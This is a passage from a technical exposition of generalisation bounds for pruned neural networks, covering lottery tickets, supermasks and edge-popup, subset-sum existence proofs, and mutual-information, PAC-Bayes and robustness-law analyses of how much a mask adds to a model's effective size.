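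For linear models, choosing the mask from the data increases the VC dimension. Consider classifiers that compute a weighted sum of p inputs, with at most k nonzero weights, and output 1 if the sum is at least zero. If the k inputs are fixed, the VC dimension is k. *High-dimensional classification by sparse logistic regression* (Abramovich and Grinshtein, 2017) proves that if the data may choose the inputs, the VC dimension is between k·log₂(2p/k) and 2k·log₂(ep/k). With Lenet's values of p and k, that is between 55,500 and 119,600, compared with 9,583 for fixed inputs.

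A small case with four inputs, one kept weight and three data points shows where the lower limit comes from. The first input is positive on all three points, and each of the other inputs is negative on a different point and positive on the other two. Keeping one input, with a positive or negative weight, gives eight classifiers, which produce all eight labellings of the three points. A fixed input can shatter only one point. The construction extends to larger k by dividing the inputs into k blocks, giving each block its own data points that are zero on all other inputs, and keeping one input per block.

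The logarithm also appears in limits that apply to every learning method. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2009), in *Minimax rates of estimation for high-dimensional linear regression over ℓq-balls*, studied linear regression with k relevant variables out of p and noise of variance σ². Under certain conditions on the inputs, the best worst-case prediction error that any method can achieve, however much computation it uses, is of order σ²·k·log(p/k)/n. If the relevant variables were known, it would be of order σ²·k/n. For classification, Abramovich and Grinshtein find a similar worst-case limit, of order √(k·ln(ep/k)/n), on the excess error over the best possible classifier.

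These are worst cases, and the degrees of freedom that a search adds don't always rise and fall with the number of masks. The number of masks is largest at a density of 50%, but in Tibshirani's example of 100 variables with no signal, the search adds the most degrees of freedom when it keeps about 32 variables. In the example with ten strong variables, a search that kept an average of only five added more than 30 degrees of freedom, far more than one that kept all ten, because many sets of five fitted about equally well, which the count of masks doesn't reflect.

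### A logarithmic factor with 60,000 images

In the worst case, choosing the mask from the data multiplies the effective size of a sparse model by a factor of order log₂(1/ρ), a ratio that Kumar and colleagues also derive. This factor is 4.8 at a density of 3.6% and only 20 at a density of one in a million. In the Lenet example, the description grows by a factor of 2.2 because each kept weight already needs 5 bits for its value. Factors of this size are minor to a theorist studying how error shrinks as n grows.

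At n = 60,000 they are not. The square-root bound is not the sharpest one for a network that makes no training errors, so a fairer test uses a better bound. A predictor with true risk above ε labels all n examples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. By the union bound, some such predictor among N does so with probability at most N·(1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this equal to δ gives

R(f) ≤ 1 − (δ/N)^(1/n)

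for every f without training errors. For the Lenet ticket this certifies an error of at most 71%, instead of 79%. If the mask had been fixed in advance, the figure would be 43%.

The same bound would need about 1.45 million training images to certify an error of 5%, or 650,000 with a fixed mask. With 60,000 images, the description would have to fit into about 4,400 bits. The ticket has 9,583 weights, but at 5 bits per weight, 4,400 bits can describe only about 890 weights if the mask is fixed, or about 270 if the description must also specify their positions.

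## What if only the mask is learned and the weights stay random?

In the Lenet example, the mask took up more than half of the ticket's 107,400 bits and the weight values the rest, assuming 5 bits per weight are enough. A supermask doesn't need this assumption, because its weights keep their random initial values and the data can influence only the mask.

If the random weights are fixed, each of the 2ᵖ masks gives exactly one predictor, so the hypothesis class is finite and p bits suffice to describe any member. The weights add nothing to the description length, however precise they are, because they are the same for every mask. Zhou and colleagues point out that one can store the whole network as a mask and a random seed. The seed adds to the description length only if someone tries several and keeps the best. Choosing among 1,000 seeds adds about 10 bits.

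### How to learn a mask

The best-known early results for supermasks are 86% accuracy on MNIST and 41% on CIFAR-10, compared with about 10% for an untrained network. Zhou and colleagues derived these masks from a network trained in the usual way, rather than training the masks directly. Each mask kept the weights that ended up large with the same sign as at the start. Applied to the original random weights, such masks reached about 80% on MNIST and 24% on CIFAR-10. The higher figures came from also replacing each random weight with a constant of the same sign.

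They then trained the mask itself by giving each weight a keep-probability, drawing a new random mask from these probabilities at every training step, and adjusting the probabilities by gradient descent. Accuracy rose to 95.3% on MNIST and 65.4% on CIFAR-10. With weights of constant magnitude, scaled up to compensate for the removed ones, it reached 98.0% on MNIST and 76.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.7% and 78.3% for the same networks with trained weights. The supermask figures are averages over masks drawn from the learned probabilities, not the accuracy of any single mask.

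Sampling makes the gradients noisy because the same subnetwork almost never comes up twice. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduced edge-popup, an algorithm that replaces the probabilities with scores. Every weight has a score, and the network uses only a fixed fraction of the weights in each layer, those with the highest scores.

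A tiny change in a score usually leaves the selection as it was, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. Edge-popup gets around this by computing the gradient as if the selection step passed each score through unchanged, a trick known as the straight-through estimator. For a weight w that leads from unit u to unit v, the score s changes by the rule

s ← s − α · (∂L/∂I) · w · Z,

where α is the learning rate, L the loss, I the total input to v and Z the output of u. The score rises when w·Z moves the input of v in the direction that lowers the loss. Removed weights get updates too, so they can return.

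On ImageNet, Ramanujan and colleagues started from a Wide ResNet-50 with 69 million weights, which had random signs and the same magnitude within each layer. They found a mask that keeps 30% of the weights and classifies 73.3% of the validation images correctly. A trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights does equally well, and a trained Wide ResNet-50 reaches 78.1%. On CIFAR-10, masks that kept between 30% and 70% of the weights worked best. Ramanujan and colleagues explain this by the number of possible masks, which is largest when half the weights are kept. Accuracy also improved when they widened the network without keeping more weights. In both cases accuracy was higher when there were more masks to choose from, but having more masks also loosens the generalisation bound.

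### Why good masks exist

*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first proof that a large enough random network has an accurate supermask. For any target ReLU network with bounded weights, a random network twice as deep and much wider has, with high probability, a mask that brings its output within ε of the target's on every input of length at most 1.

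In the proof, the pruned network approximates the target network one weight at a time. Suppose the target multiplies an input x by a weight w. The random network has an extra layer at this point, and each hidden unit in it computes v·max(0, u·x), where u and v are random. If u and x are both positive, the unit contributes u·v·x, so it acts like a weight of u·v. A unit with negative u does the same for negative x. The mask keeps one unit with positive u and one with negative u, both with u·v close to w, and removes the others.

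Finding one product within ε of w takes at least on the order of 1/ε random candidates, and the errors add up across layers. For a target with d units per layer and ℓ layers, the random network needs width of order d⁵ℓ²/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, reduced this to order d·log(dℓ/min(ε, δ)), where δ is the probability of failure. They add up several candidates instead of waiting for one good one. The mask can keep any subset of the candidates because the next unit sums its inputs. With n candidates there are 2ⁿ subsets, and their sums mostly fall in a range of width around √n. The typical distance between neighbouring sums therefore shrinks almost as fast as 2⁻ⁿ, and about log(1/ε) candidates are enough. George Lueker had proved the underlying theorem about random subset sums in 1998.

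The hidden layer can stay this narrow because the outputs share it. Each input has its own group of random hidden units, and each output has its own mask over that group.

Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020), in *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need*, independently found another logarithmic construction. For a target network with ten layers of 100 units and an error of 0.01, their bound requires 630 random hidden units per target weight, compared with 2 × 10¹⁵ for the corresponding bound of Malach and colleagues. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) extended the existence proofs to transformers, the architecture behind large language models.

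### One weight, written as a mask

In the construction of Orseau and colleagues, the mask encodes the information in a weight. In an idealised version, the candidates for one weight are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/128, and the mask entries are the weight's first seven binary digits. To approximate w = 0.7, the mask keeps 1/2, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/128, which add up to about 0.695. This mask is 1011001, which matches the first seven binary digits of 0.7.

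Random candidates work in much the same way. Suppose a group of hidden units gives the eight products 0.83, −0.46, 0.27, −0.91, 0.58, 0.14, −0.35 and 0.64, and the target weight is 0.70. The closest single candidate is off by 0.06, but the mask 10010101 gives 0.83 − 0.91 + 0.14 + 0.64 = 0.70, and 00100111 gives 0.27 + 0.14 − 0.35 + 0.64 = 0.70. The other 254 masks are off by more than 0.01.

Writing down a number between −1 and 1 to within 0.01 takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Narrowing 256 masks down to the two that work takes log₂(256/2) = 7 bits. Fixing the weights at random therefore doesn't shorten the description, because the mask takes about as many bits to describe as the value of w did. A ReLU network needs a second group of candidates for negative inputs, which doubles the number of mask entries.

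No cleverer construction can avoid this. A random network with p weights has 2ᵖ masks, and each mask gives one function. Kumar and Natale (2025), in *Quantization vs Pruning*, consider targets with d² weights, each taken from a grid between −1 and 1 with spacing g, so that each weight has 2/g + 1 possible values. If every such target is to have a matching mask with probability at least q, the random network must satisfy

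p ≥ d²·log₂(2/g + 1) + log₂ q.

A spacing of 1/16 gives 33 values, or just over 5 bits per weight, so the random network needs at least five weights for each target weight. Kumar and Natale also prove that a constant multiple of this number is enough to reproduce the target exactly.

The proof uses a sharp threshold from the theory of number partitioning. If n whole numbers are drawn at random between −M and M, there are typically exponentially many subsets that add up to a given target when n is larger than log₂ M, and almost never any when n is smaller. The threshold is therefore about one random number per bit of precision. *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets* (Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale, 2026) derives the exact and approximate cases from a single theorem, in which the probability of failure falls exponentially as the network gets wider.

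In practice, the mask can take many more bits than the weights it replaces. Pensia and colleagues trained an MNIST network with 397,000 weights and rebuilt each weight from about 21 random candidates. The rebuilt network had the same test accuracy, 97.19%. At a precision of 0.01, the original weights would take about 2.6 million bits, while a mask over all the candidates takes 8.3 million. The extra bits made the weights more precise than the network needed, since most of the rebuilt weights were off by far less than 0.01.

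We can make a similar comparison between the ImageNet supermask and a trained ResNet-34, which are equally accurate. The mask covers 69 million weights at a density of 30%, so it takes 60.8 million bits to describe. The trained ResNet-34 has the same description length at 2.8 bits per weight. If it can keep its accuracy with fewer bits per weight, its description is shorter than the mask's.

### The bound for published supermasks

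For a supermask, the complexity term in the finite-class bound counts only the mask, whose length we again convert from bits to nats. The table includes a supermask from *Double-Scoring* (Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues, 2026), which uses FashionMNIST, a collection of small images of clothing.

| Supermask | Weights (p) | Density (ρ) | Mask, bits | Training images (n) | Bound on the gap |
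|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, MNIST | 266,200 | any | at most 266,200 | 55,000 | 1.30 |
| Christopherson and colleagues, FashionMNIST | 334,336 | 10% | 156,800 | 5,000 | 3.3 |
| Ramanujan and colleagues, ImageNet | 69 million | 30% | 60.8 million | 1.28 million | 4.1 |

All three bounds are vacuous. The MNIST figure holds for every mask at once, so it also covers averages over sampled masks.

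For ImageNet, a bound below 1 would require a mask that can be encoded in at most 3.7 million bits. Such a mask could keep only about 0.6% of the weights, whereas the published mask keeps 30%. Zhou and colleagues report learned masks that keep between 11% and 93% of the weights. For their MNIST network, even a mask that keeps 11% would give a bound of 0.92, which is worse than the 0.90 error of random guessing.

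The 5-bit Lenet ticket had a bound of 0.79. With the same number of training images, a Lenet supermask can match that bound only if it keeps at most about 8% of the weights. The supermask needs no bits for the weight values, but it usually has to keep many more weights to be accurate.

A mask that removes whole units is far shorter. Lenet has 400 hidden units, so such a mask takes 400 bits, and with 60,000 training images the bound on the gap is 0.05. But these masks can express much less. For networks with one hidden layer, Malach and colleagues show that choosing which random units to keep is equivalent, up to a polynomial difference in width, to leaving the hidden layer random and training only the output weights. Earlier work had shown that such a model can approximate even a single ReLU only if the number of units or the size of the weights grows exponentially with the input dimension.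 So although the bound on the gap is good, there may be no mask of this kind that makes the network accurate.

### Finding the mask, and trusting it

The existence proofs start from a target network that already does the task, so anyone who has the target has already solved the learning problem. Building the mask from that target can be fast. Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale solved enough subset-sum problems for a network of 25 million 8-bit weights in about 33 minutes on one processor.

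Without a target, finding the best mask is hard in the worst case. Orseau and colleagues write that "Pruning is as hard as learning." Malach and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm for finding the best mask in any random three-layer network would also find a near-optimal two-layer network for any data. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no such algorithm exists.

Edge-popup often succeeds in this search anyway, but it depends on choosing a good density for each layer in advance. Christopherson and colleagues remove this choice by giving each layer twice as many scores as weights, so half the scores belong to no weight. The algorithm keeps the top half of all the scores, so the number of weights it keeps can vary during training. Learning each layer's density from the data adds only about 61 bits to the description of their FashionMNIST mask.

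At 10% density, their method reached 78.0% and edge-popup 77.7%, a difference within the variation between runs. At 5% density, edge-popup fell to 60.6%. They also applied masks found by other methods to the untrained initial weights. At 10% density, an IMP mask gave 64.2%, so IMP masks alone hold a good deal of information about the task. A SNIP mask gave 9.5%, no better than guessing.

The theorems also don't imply that a mask with low training error will have low error on new data. Pensia and colleagues prove that, with high probability, one random network contains a mask for every target of a given shape at the same time. If some network of that shape can fit shuffled labels, then for small enough ε the random network also has a mask that fits them. The memorising network of Kumar, Luo and Sellke is an explicit example, since it stores the training set in a mask over random units. The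 theorem therefore guarantees bad masks as well as good ones, and both kinds can have the same training error.

Networks also overfit in the first experiments with trained masks. Zhou and colleagues learned masks for Conv-4 and Conv-6 on CIFAR-10 and saw significant overfitting even though the weights stayed fixed, so they had to stop training early.

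## What if the mask depends only weakly on the data?

Counting the possible masks gives 59,500 bits for Lenet at 3.6% density, even if someone drew the mask at random or pruning would return the same mask on every training set. The mutual information I(m; D) between the mask and the data is zero in both cases. It reaches 59,500 bits only if the data fully determine the mask and all masks are about equally likely.

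### A bound on the average gap

Russo and Zou proved the first bound of this kind, for an analyst who computes many estimates from one data set and then chooses which to report. Suppose the estimates are the training errors of a list of predictors, with each error scored as 0 or 1. Let I be the mutual information, in nats, between the choice and the list of training errors. Then the chosen predictor f satisfies

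average of R(f) − r(f) ≤ √( I / (2n) ).

The average is over the random draw of the training set and any randomness in the choice. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, extended the result to infinite classes. They mostly use I(f; D), the mutual information between the predictor and the whole training set, which is never smaller than Russo and Zou's quantity but is often easier to work with.

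We can check the bound on the earlier example with two masks and two random labels. Both masks are equally likely to be chosen, so the entropy of the choice is 1 bit. If the labels agree, they determine the choice, and if they disagree, a coin toss does. Knowing the data therefore leaves half a bit of uncertainty on average, so the mutual information is the other half bit, or 0.35 nats. With n = 2 the bound is √(0.35/4) ≈ 0.29, and the actual average gap is 0.25. Counting the two masks would give a bound of 0.42.

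### Why the bound holds

The proof compares two ways of pairing predictors with training sets. Let P be the distribution of pairs (D, f) that training produces. Let Q be the distribution we get by pairing each predictor with an unrelated training set. The KL divergence of P from Q is exactly I(f; D). A standard inequality, due to Donsker and Varadhan, holds for any function F of the pair:

KL(P‖Q) ≥ (average of F under P) − ln(average of exp(F) under Q).

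Take F = t·n·(R(f) − r(f)) for some t > 0. Under Q the predictor was chosen without looking at the training set it is paired with, so Hoeffding's inequality applies and limits the average of exp(F) to exp(n·t²/8). Rearranging gives

average of R(f) − r(f) ≤ I(f; D)/(t·n) + t/8,

which is the inequality for the best of a million masks with I in place of ln N. The best choice of t therefore gives √(I/(2n)).

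The mutual information is at most the entropy of the choice, which is at most ln N, so the new bound on the average gap is at least as good as the counting bound.

The bound still allows little dependence on the data. With n = 60,000, guaranteeing an average gap of at most 0.05 requires I ≤ 2 × 60,000 × 0.05² = 300 nats, or about 433 bits. Here I is the mutual information between the training data and the whole output of training, both the mask and the weight values. Describing the Lenet ticket takes 107,400 bits.

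### Splitting the information between mask and weights

For a ticket (m, w), the chain rule of mutual information gives

I(m, w; D) = I(m; D) + I(w; D | m).

The first term is the information about the training set in the positions of the kept weights. It is zero for a random mask and for a mask chosen on separate data. The second term is the additional information in the weight values once the mask is known. It is zero for a supermask. Kumar and colleagues bound the second term by the average logarithm of the number of weight settings that the chosen mask allows. For the Lenet ticket with 5-bit weights, this bound is 47,900 bits.

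Weak dependence of the mask on the data is therefore not enough to give this ticket a small bound. Even if I(m; D) were zero, the bound on the gap would still be 0.53 unless the weight values also held less information than their length allows. For the bound to fall to 0.05, the 9,583 kept weights could hold at most 0.045 bits each.

Xu and Raginsky apply the same rule to longer chains of steps that reuse one data set, such as model selection followed by learning. IMP is such a chain, but adding up its rounds overstates the information. Each round removes a fifth of the surviving weights, and describing which ones takes 0.72 bits per survivor, so fifteen rounds on Lenet add up to about 930,000 bits. Most of these bits record the round in which each weight was removed. The final mask does not contain this history, so its information is still at most about 59,500 bits.

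### Choosing a class, then any weights in it

Kumar and colleagues prove two theorems, C.1 and C.2, that use mutual information for the mask alone and a classical measure of complexity for the weights. In Theorem C.1, every fixed-mask class has VC dimension at most d, and the procedure chooses one of the classes with I = I(m; D). With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor in the chosen class then has a gap of at most order

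√( (d·ln(2en/d) + I/δ + ln(2/δ)) / n ).

If δ is a fixed constant and we ignore the logarithm, the bound is the same as for a single class of VC dimension d + I. Kumar and colleagues call this sum an "effective VC dimension".

The proof uses the largest gap in each fixed-mask class. Replacing one training example changes this maximum by at most 1/n, so it stays close to its average over training sets, much as a single predictor's gap does. The argument with P and Q then applies to classes in place of predictors. Averaged over training sets, the largest gap in the chosen class exceeds the bound for a class fixed in advance by at most √(I(m; D)/(2n)).

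Dupuis, Viallard and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory* that the usual proof would fail if applied directly to the chosen class. That proof swaps training examples with fresh ones and requires the class to stay the same, but a swap can change a class that depends on the training set.

Theorem C.2 replaces the VC dimension with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random signs. Each training example gets a random sign, +1 or −1, and we find the member of the class whose outputs match the signs best. The Rademacher complexity is the average of this best match over random draws of the signs. It can be much smaller than the VC dimension implies, for instance if the weights are small. The theorem bounds the gap by twice the Rademacher complexity of the chosen class plus a term of order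 √((I/δ + ln(4/δ))/n).

Both theorems suit lottery tickets because they cover every setting of the kept weights. As long as the mask stays the same, one can reset the weights or rewind them to step 500, then retrain them on the same data any number of times without adding to I. This holds even though the weights at step 500 already depend on the data.

However, the bound for the fixed-mask class must be good to begin with. For Lenet the VC bound on that class is vacuous, and with 5-bit weights the bound is again 0.53. Combining the two theorems also means adding two square roots, whereas the chain rule adds the quantities under one root. If the mask held its full 59,500 bits, the result would be 0.53 + 0.59 = 1.12 instead of 0.79.

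### High confidence

A small average gap does not rule out a large gap on some training sets. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2020) describes a procedure that usually returns a fixed predictor but overfits completely with some small probability p. Its mutual information is still small, because mutual information is an average and so is not very sensitive to rare failures.

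To get a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ, Xu and Raginsky therefore divide the information by δ. The gap is then at most

√( 2·(I/δ + ln(2/δ)) / n ).

With n = 60,000 and 95% confidence, a gap of 0.05 allows only 3.6 nats (about 5 bits) of mutual information between the mask and the data. The union bound depends on the confidence level only through ln(1/δ), so for the same gap and confidence it allows a list of predictors that takes 428 bits to index. For a supermask with the dimensions of the Lenet ticket, mutual information gives a better 95% guarantee than counting only if the mask contains less than about 740 bits of information about the data, out of a possible 59,500.

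The constants in Theorem C.1 are even larger. With n = 60,000 and 95% confidence, the term that accounts for the choice of mask adds 9 points to the bound even if the mask is independent of the data. The theorem describes how the gap scales with d, I and n, but is of little use for certifying a particular network.

### Estimating the information

Mutual information depends on the unknown distribution of the data, and a single pruning run gives only one mask, from which nobody can tell how different the mask would have been with other data.

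If pruning is deterministic and the initial weights are fixed, the training set D completely determines the mask m, so I(m; D) equals the entropy of the mask over fresh training sets, as Kumar and colleagues note. Weak dependence then means that different training sets usually give exactly the same mask. If fresh data would flip 100 borderline decisions independently, each with probability one half, the entropy would be 100 bits, and choosing the mask would add at most 2.4 points to the average generalisation gap at n = 60,000. The limit would be 7.6 points with 1,000 such decisions and 24 with 10,000. The entropy is the same whether or not these decisions affect the network's predictions.

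Measuring the mask's entropy directly is infeasible for a real network. One could prune on many fresh training sets and count how often each mask appears, but an estimate from N runs can't exceed log₂ N bits, so even 32,000 runs could show at most 15 bits. Kumar and colleagues computed the information this way, but only for networks with 21 weights. Bounds such as that of Nong and Ledent avoid the problem because they have no information term, but they are no tighter when the mask depends only weakly on the data.

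Random initial weights can lower I(m; D) for bounds that cover a whole fixed-mask class. An IMP mask may reveal much less about the data to someone who doesn't know the initial weights than to someone who does. The smaller quantity is enough for these bounds, because the fixed-mask class contains every setting of the weights and so does not depend on where training started. The resulting guarantee is an average over initial weights as well as training sets. Supermasks do not get this reduction, because their initial weights are part of the predictor.

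### Infinite information in the weights

A mask has at most 2^p possible values, so I(m; D) is at most p bits. I(w; D | m) has no such limit if the weights are real numbers. Steinke and Zakynthinou explain that a single example drawn from a continuous distribution contains infinite information, because its exact value takes infinitely many digits to write. The average of n Gaussian numbers has infinite mutual information with those numbers, although it hardly overfits.

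Threshold classifiers, which have VC dimension 1, show the same failure. For any procedure that always returns a threshold consistent with the training labels, the mutual information between the threshold and the training data grows without limit, for some data distribution, as the number of possible inputs grows. The VC bound stays good however many inputs there are. This is a reason to use mutual information only for the mask, as Theorems C.1 and C.2 do.

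One repair is to round the weights to a finite grid. Another is to change what the information is about.

### Conditional mutual information

Steinke and Zakynthinou imagine drawing n pairs of examples and tossing a coin for each pair to decide which example goes into the training set. The conditional mutual information, or CMI, is the mutual information between the output of training and the n coin tosses, given all 2n examples. It measures how well someone could pick out the training examples from the pairs by looking at the trained network. The unused examples exist only in the analysis.

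CMI is at most n bits, even for real-valued weights, because there are only n coin tosses. Revealing an exact copy of one training example adds one bit. In the memorising network of Kumar and colleagues, the mask has about 5,200 bits of mutual information with the data for each MNIST-sized image, but only one bit of CMI.

The average gap is at most √(2·CMI/n), with CMI in nats. The constant is worse than in the bound for I. At n = 60,000, this bound guarantees an average gap of at most 0.05 if CMI is at most 75 nats, or 108 bits. If the network makes no training errors, a second bound of Steinke and Zakynthinou limits its average true risk to 3·CMI/n. This guarantees an average error of at most 5% if CMI is at most 1,000 nats, or about 1,440 bits.

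Suppose a procedure chooses a supermask using only the first 100 of 60,000 images. Ordinary mutual information could be as large as the information in those 100 images. CMI is at most 100 bits, or 69 nats, because the mask can depend on only 100 of the coin tosses, and the resulting bound on the average gap is 4.8 points. A direct argument gives a tighter bound, since the other 59,900 images played no part in the choice and the first 100 can change the training error by at most 0.17 points. CMI is more useful when the mask depends a little on every example, because the direct argument needs examples that played no part in the choice.

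For any class of VC dimension d, some procedure that minimises the training error has CMI of at most d·ln n + 2. This bound does not hold for every such procedure, because when several predictors fit equally well, a badly designed procedure could encode information about the data in its choice among them. The result therefore gives no bound for gradient descent on a pruned network.

CMI also cannot guarantee a failure probability below CMI/n, according to Steinke and Zakynthinou, and ordinary mutual information has a similar limit. In addition, low CMI at each step does not guarantee low CMI overall when later steps depend on earlier ones. Choosing a mask and training the weights may each have low CMI when analysed alone, but because the weights are trained with knowledge of the mask, the two steps together can overfit.

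### Adding noise

Another approach is to design the pruning procedure so that the mask contains little information about the training data. Differential privacy is the best-known way to do this. A randomised procedure is ε-differentially private if replacing any one training example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most exp(ε), which is about 1.11 for ε = 0.1.

An ε-differentially private procedure has I ≤ ε²·n/2 nats, as Steinke and Zakynthinou recall. For ε = 0.1 and n = 60,000 this is 300 nats. The bound then gives an average gap of at most ε/2 for any n, which is 0.05 here. A sequence of private steps on the same data is also still private, whereas low CMI is not preserved in this way. With the class-based bounds, only the choice of mask has to be private, so the kept weights can be trained in the ordinary way.

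Deterministic IMP is not private for any finite ε, because replacing one example can make a previously impossible mask certain. A private version would have to add noise, for example to the weight magnitudes before comparing them. The noise would then determine whether many borderline weights are kept, and the mask would contain less information about the data.

Xu and Raginsky analyse the Gibbs algorithm, which draws its output at random but favours low training error. For supermasks, it would pick mask m with probability proportional to Q(m)·exp(−β·r(m)), where Q is a distribution fixed before seeing the data, r(m) is the training error of the masked network, and β sets how strongly the draw favours accurate masks. The average gap is at most β/(2n), so with n = 60,000, β can be as large as 6,000 while the bound stays at 0.05. At that β, if Q gives two masks the same probability and one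 has a training error one percentage point lower, that mask is exp(60) times as likely to be picked.

The Gibbs algorithm favours accurate masks, but inaccurate ones may be so numerous that it usually draws one of them. Xu and Raginsky bound the algorithm's average true risk by the risk of the best predictor plus ln(1/Q)/β + β/(2n), where Q is the prior probability of that predictor. If Q is uniform over the masks of Lenet's size at 3.6% density, ln(1/Q) is 41,200 nats, and dividing by β = 6,000 gives 6.9. The bound on the true risk is therefore vacuous, even though the gap between training and true error is guaranteed to be small. With enough noise, the training error is a good estimate of the true error, but both may be high.

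### Priors over masks

Dupuis and colleagues avoid the division by δ with a PAC-Bayes bound for hypothesis sets that depend on the data. Applied to masks, it needs a prior π over masks, fixed before seeing the data, and a posterior ρ from which pruning draws its mask. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, the largest gap in the chosen fixed-mask class, averaged over masks drawn from ρ, is at most

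2·(average Rademacher complexity) + 6·√( (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) ).

The bound depends on δ only through log(1/δ). Anyone who knows the prior and the posterior can compute the KL divergence for the actual training set, without considering what other training sets would have produced.

If pruning returns a single mask m, the divergence is ln(1/π(m)), the description length of the mask in nats. With a uniform prior over Lenet masks at 3.6% density, this is again 41,200 nats, so the bound is no tighter than the counting bound.

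An identity used by Xu and Raginsky shows how much a better prior could gain. Averaged over training sets, the divergence equals

I(m; D) + KL(overall distribution of masks ‖ π),

where the overall distribution is the one that pruning produces across all training sets. The best possible prior is that overall distribution, and its average cost is exactly the mutual information. Using it would be legitimate, since it does not depend on the particular training set, but nobody knows it. Any other prior costs more, by an amount that depends on how badly it predicts which masks pruning tends to return.

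### Stability instead of information

In *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2025), Tuci, Bastian and colleagues argue that the information terms in this family of bounds are impossible to compute and can be infinite. They replace these terms with a measure of how much the chosen set of predictors changes when a few training examples change. Their sets contain the weights a network passes through during training.

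If the stability measure falls in proportion to 1/n, their bound falls as n^(−1/3), more slowly than the usual n^(−1/2). It also limits only the average gap, so it does not guarantee a small gap with high confidence.

Applying stability to masks would take extra work. Stability builds on an earlier definition by Foster and colleagues, which requires every predictor in the old set to have a counterpart in the new set with nearly the same loss on every example. Suppose that replacing one image makes pruning keep weight 8 instead of weight 7. The old fixed-mask class includes networks in which weight 7 is very large, and the new class may contain no counterpart for them. A stability bound for whole fixed-mask classes would therefore probably need a limit on the size of the weights, even if only one entry in the mask had moved.

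## Is a ticket found by training really a small model?

The Lenet ticket at 3.6% density has 9,583 weights, but its mask may hold up to 59,500 bits of information about the training data. Kumar and colleagues argue that this information acts as extra parameters, so a sparse ticket is not necessarily a small model. They want to explain why methods that choose the mask before training, such as SNIP, give less accurate networks at high sparsity than either IMP or magnitude pruning after training, which removes the smallest weights of a trained network.

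The argument extends a theorem about networks that fit noisy labels smoothly.

### The law of robustness

Fitting n labels takes roughly n parameters, just as solving n equations takes n unknowns. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that fitting n noisy labels smoothly takes about n·d parameters, where d is the number of coordinates in each input.

The Lipschitz constant Lip(f) measures the smoothness of a network f. It is the largest value of |f(x) − f(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖ over all pairs of distinct inputs. If Lip(f) is 1, moving the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.1. A small constant makes a network robust, because a tiny change to an image cannot alter the output much.

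Labels lie between −1 and 1, and the error is the squared difference between output and label. The noise level σ² is the average variance of the label given the input. Flipping 10% of ±1 labels at random gives σ² = 0.36, and no predictor can then have a lower expected error on new data. A network whose training error is clearly below σ² has therefore fitted some of the noise.

The theorem also needs an assumption about the inputs, called isoperimetry. For every function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0,

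P( |f(x) − average of f| ≥ t ) ≤ 2·exp( −d·t² / (2c·L²) ),

where c is a constant that depends on the distribution. In other words, a smooth function of a high-dimensional input is nearly constant, with most of its values within about L/√d of the average. Gaussian inputs scaled to a length near 1 satisfy this, and so do points spread evenly over a sphere.

Under these assumptions, take any class of networks with p parameters of moderate size. With high probability, every network in the class whose training error is at most σ² − ε satisfies, up to logarithmic factors,

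Lip(f) ≥ (ε/σ)·√( n·d / p ).

To keep the Lipschitz constant near 1, p must be about n·d. This lower bound is nearly tight, because placing a smooth bump of the right height at every training input fits the data and takes n·(d + 1) numbers to describe.

Bubeck and Sellke tried the law on MNIST but warned that the comparison is highly speculative. They guessed that the images have an effective dimension between 15 and 150, far below their 784 pixels, which puts n·d between about 10⁶ and 10⁷. In earlier experiments by other researchers, networks trained to resist small changes to the images became accurate once they had between 2 × 10⁵ and 3 × 10⁶ parameters.

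### Why fitting noise takes information

Suppose there are n = 10,000 inputs of dimension d = 100 with c = 1, and each label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Take one network with Lipschitz constant 1, fixed before the data are drawn, whose outputs average zero. Its outputs mostly stay within about 0.1 of zero. An output reaches +1 or −1, ten times that distance, with a probability of about exp(−50), so the network fits all 10,000 labels with a probability of roughly exp(−500,000).

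By the union bound, a class of N such networks is unlikely to contain one that fits unless ln N is at least about 500,000 nats (720,000 bits). Without the smoothness limit, a class of about 2^10,000 networks is enough.

The general proof has to handle labels that are only partly noise:

1. Write each label as y = g(x) + z, where g(x) is the average label at x and z is the noise. Expanding the square, the training error is the average of z², plus twice the average of z·(g(x) − f(x)), plus the average of (g(x) − f(x))². The average of z² is close to σ², and the average of z·g(x) is close to zero. An error of at most σ² − ε therefore forces the average of f(x)·z to be at least ε/4.
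2. The constant part of f contributes little to this correlation, because the noise averages out. At least ε/8 must come from the variation of f around its mean.
3. For a network fixed in advance, isoperimetry keeps that part of the correlation to a typical size of L/√(nd).
4. Training chooses the network after seeing the data. Bubeck and Sellke apply a union bound over a fine grid of weights. Kumar and colleagues instead apply a lemma of Xu and Raginsky. With probability 1 − δ, it limits the correlation of the chosen network to order L·√( (I/δ + ln(2/δ)) / (nd) ), where I is the mutual information between the network and the data.
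5. The chain rule again splits I between the mask and the weights, and the size of the grid limits the weights' share.

Xu and Raginsky used their lemma to show that low information keeps the generalisation gap small. Here the correlation with the noise has to be large, so the information has to be large too.

### The effective parameter count

The result is Theorem 5.6 of Kumar and colleagues. With probability at least 1 − δ, a pruned network with training error at most σ² − ε satisfies

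Lip(f) ≥ ( ε / (1152·√c) ) · √( n·d·δ / (p_eff + (δ/2)·ln(4/δ)) ),

where the effective parameter count is

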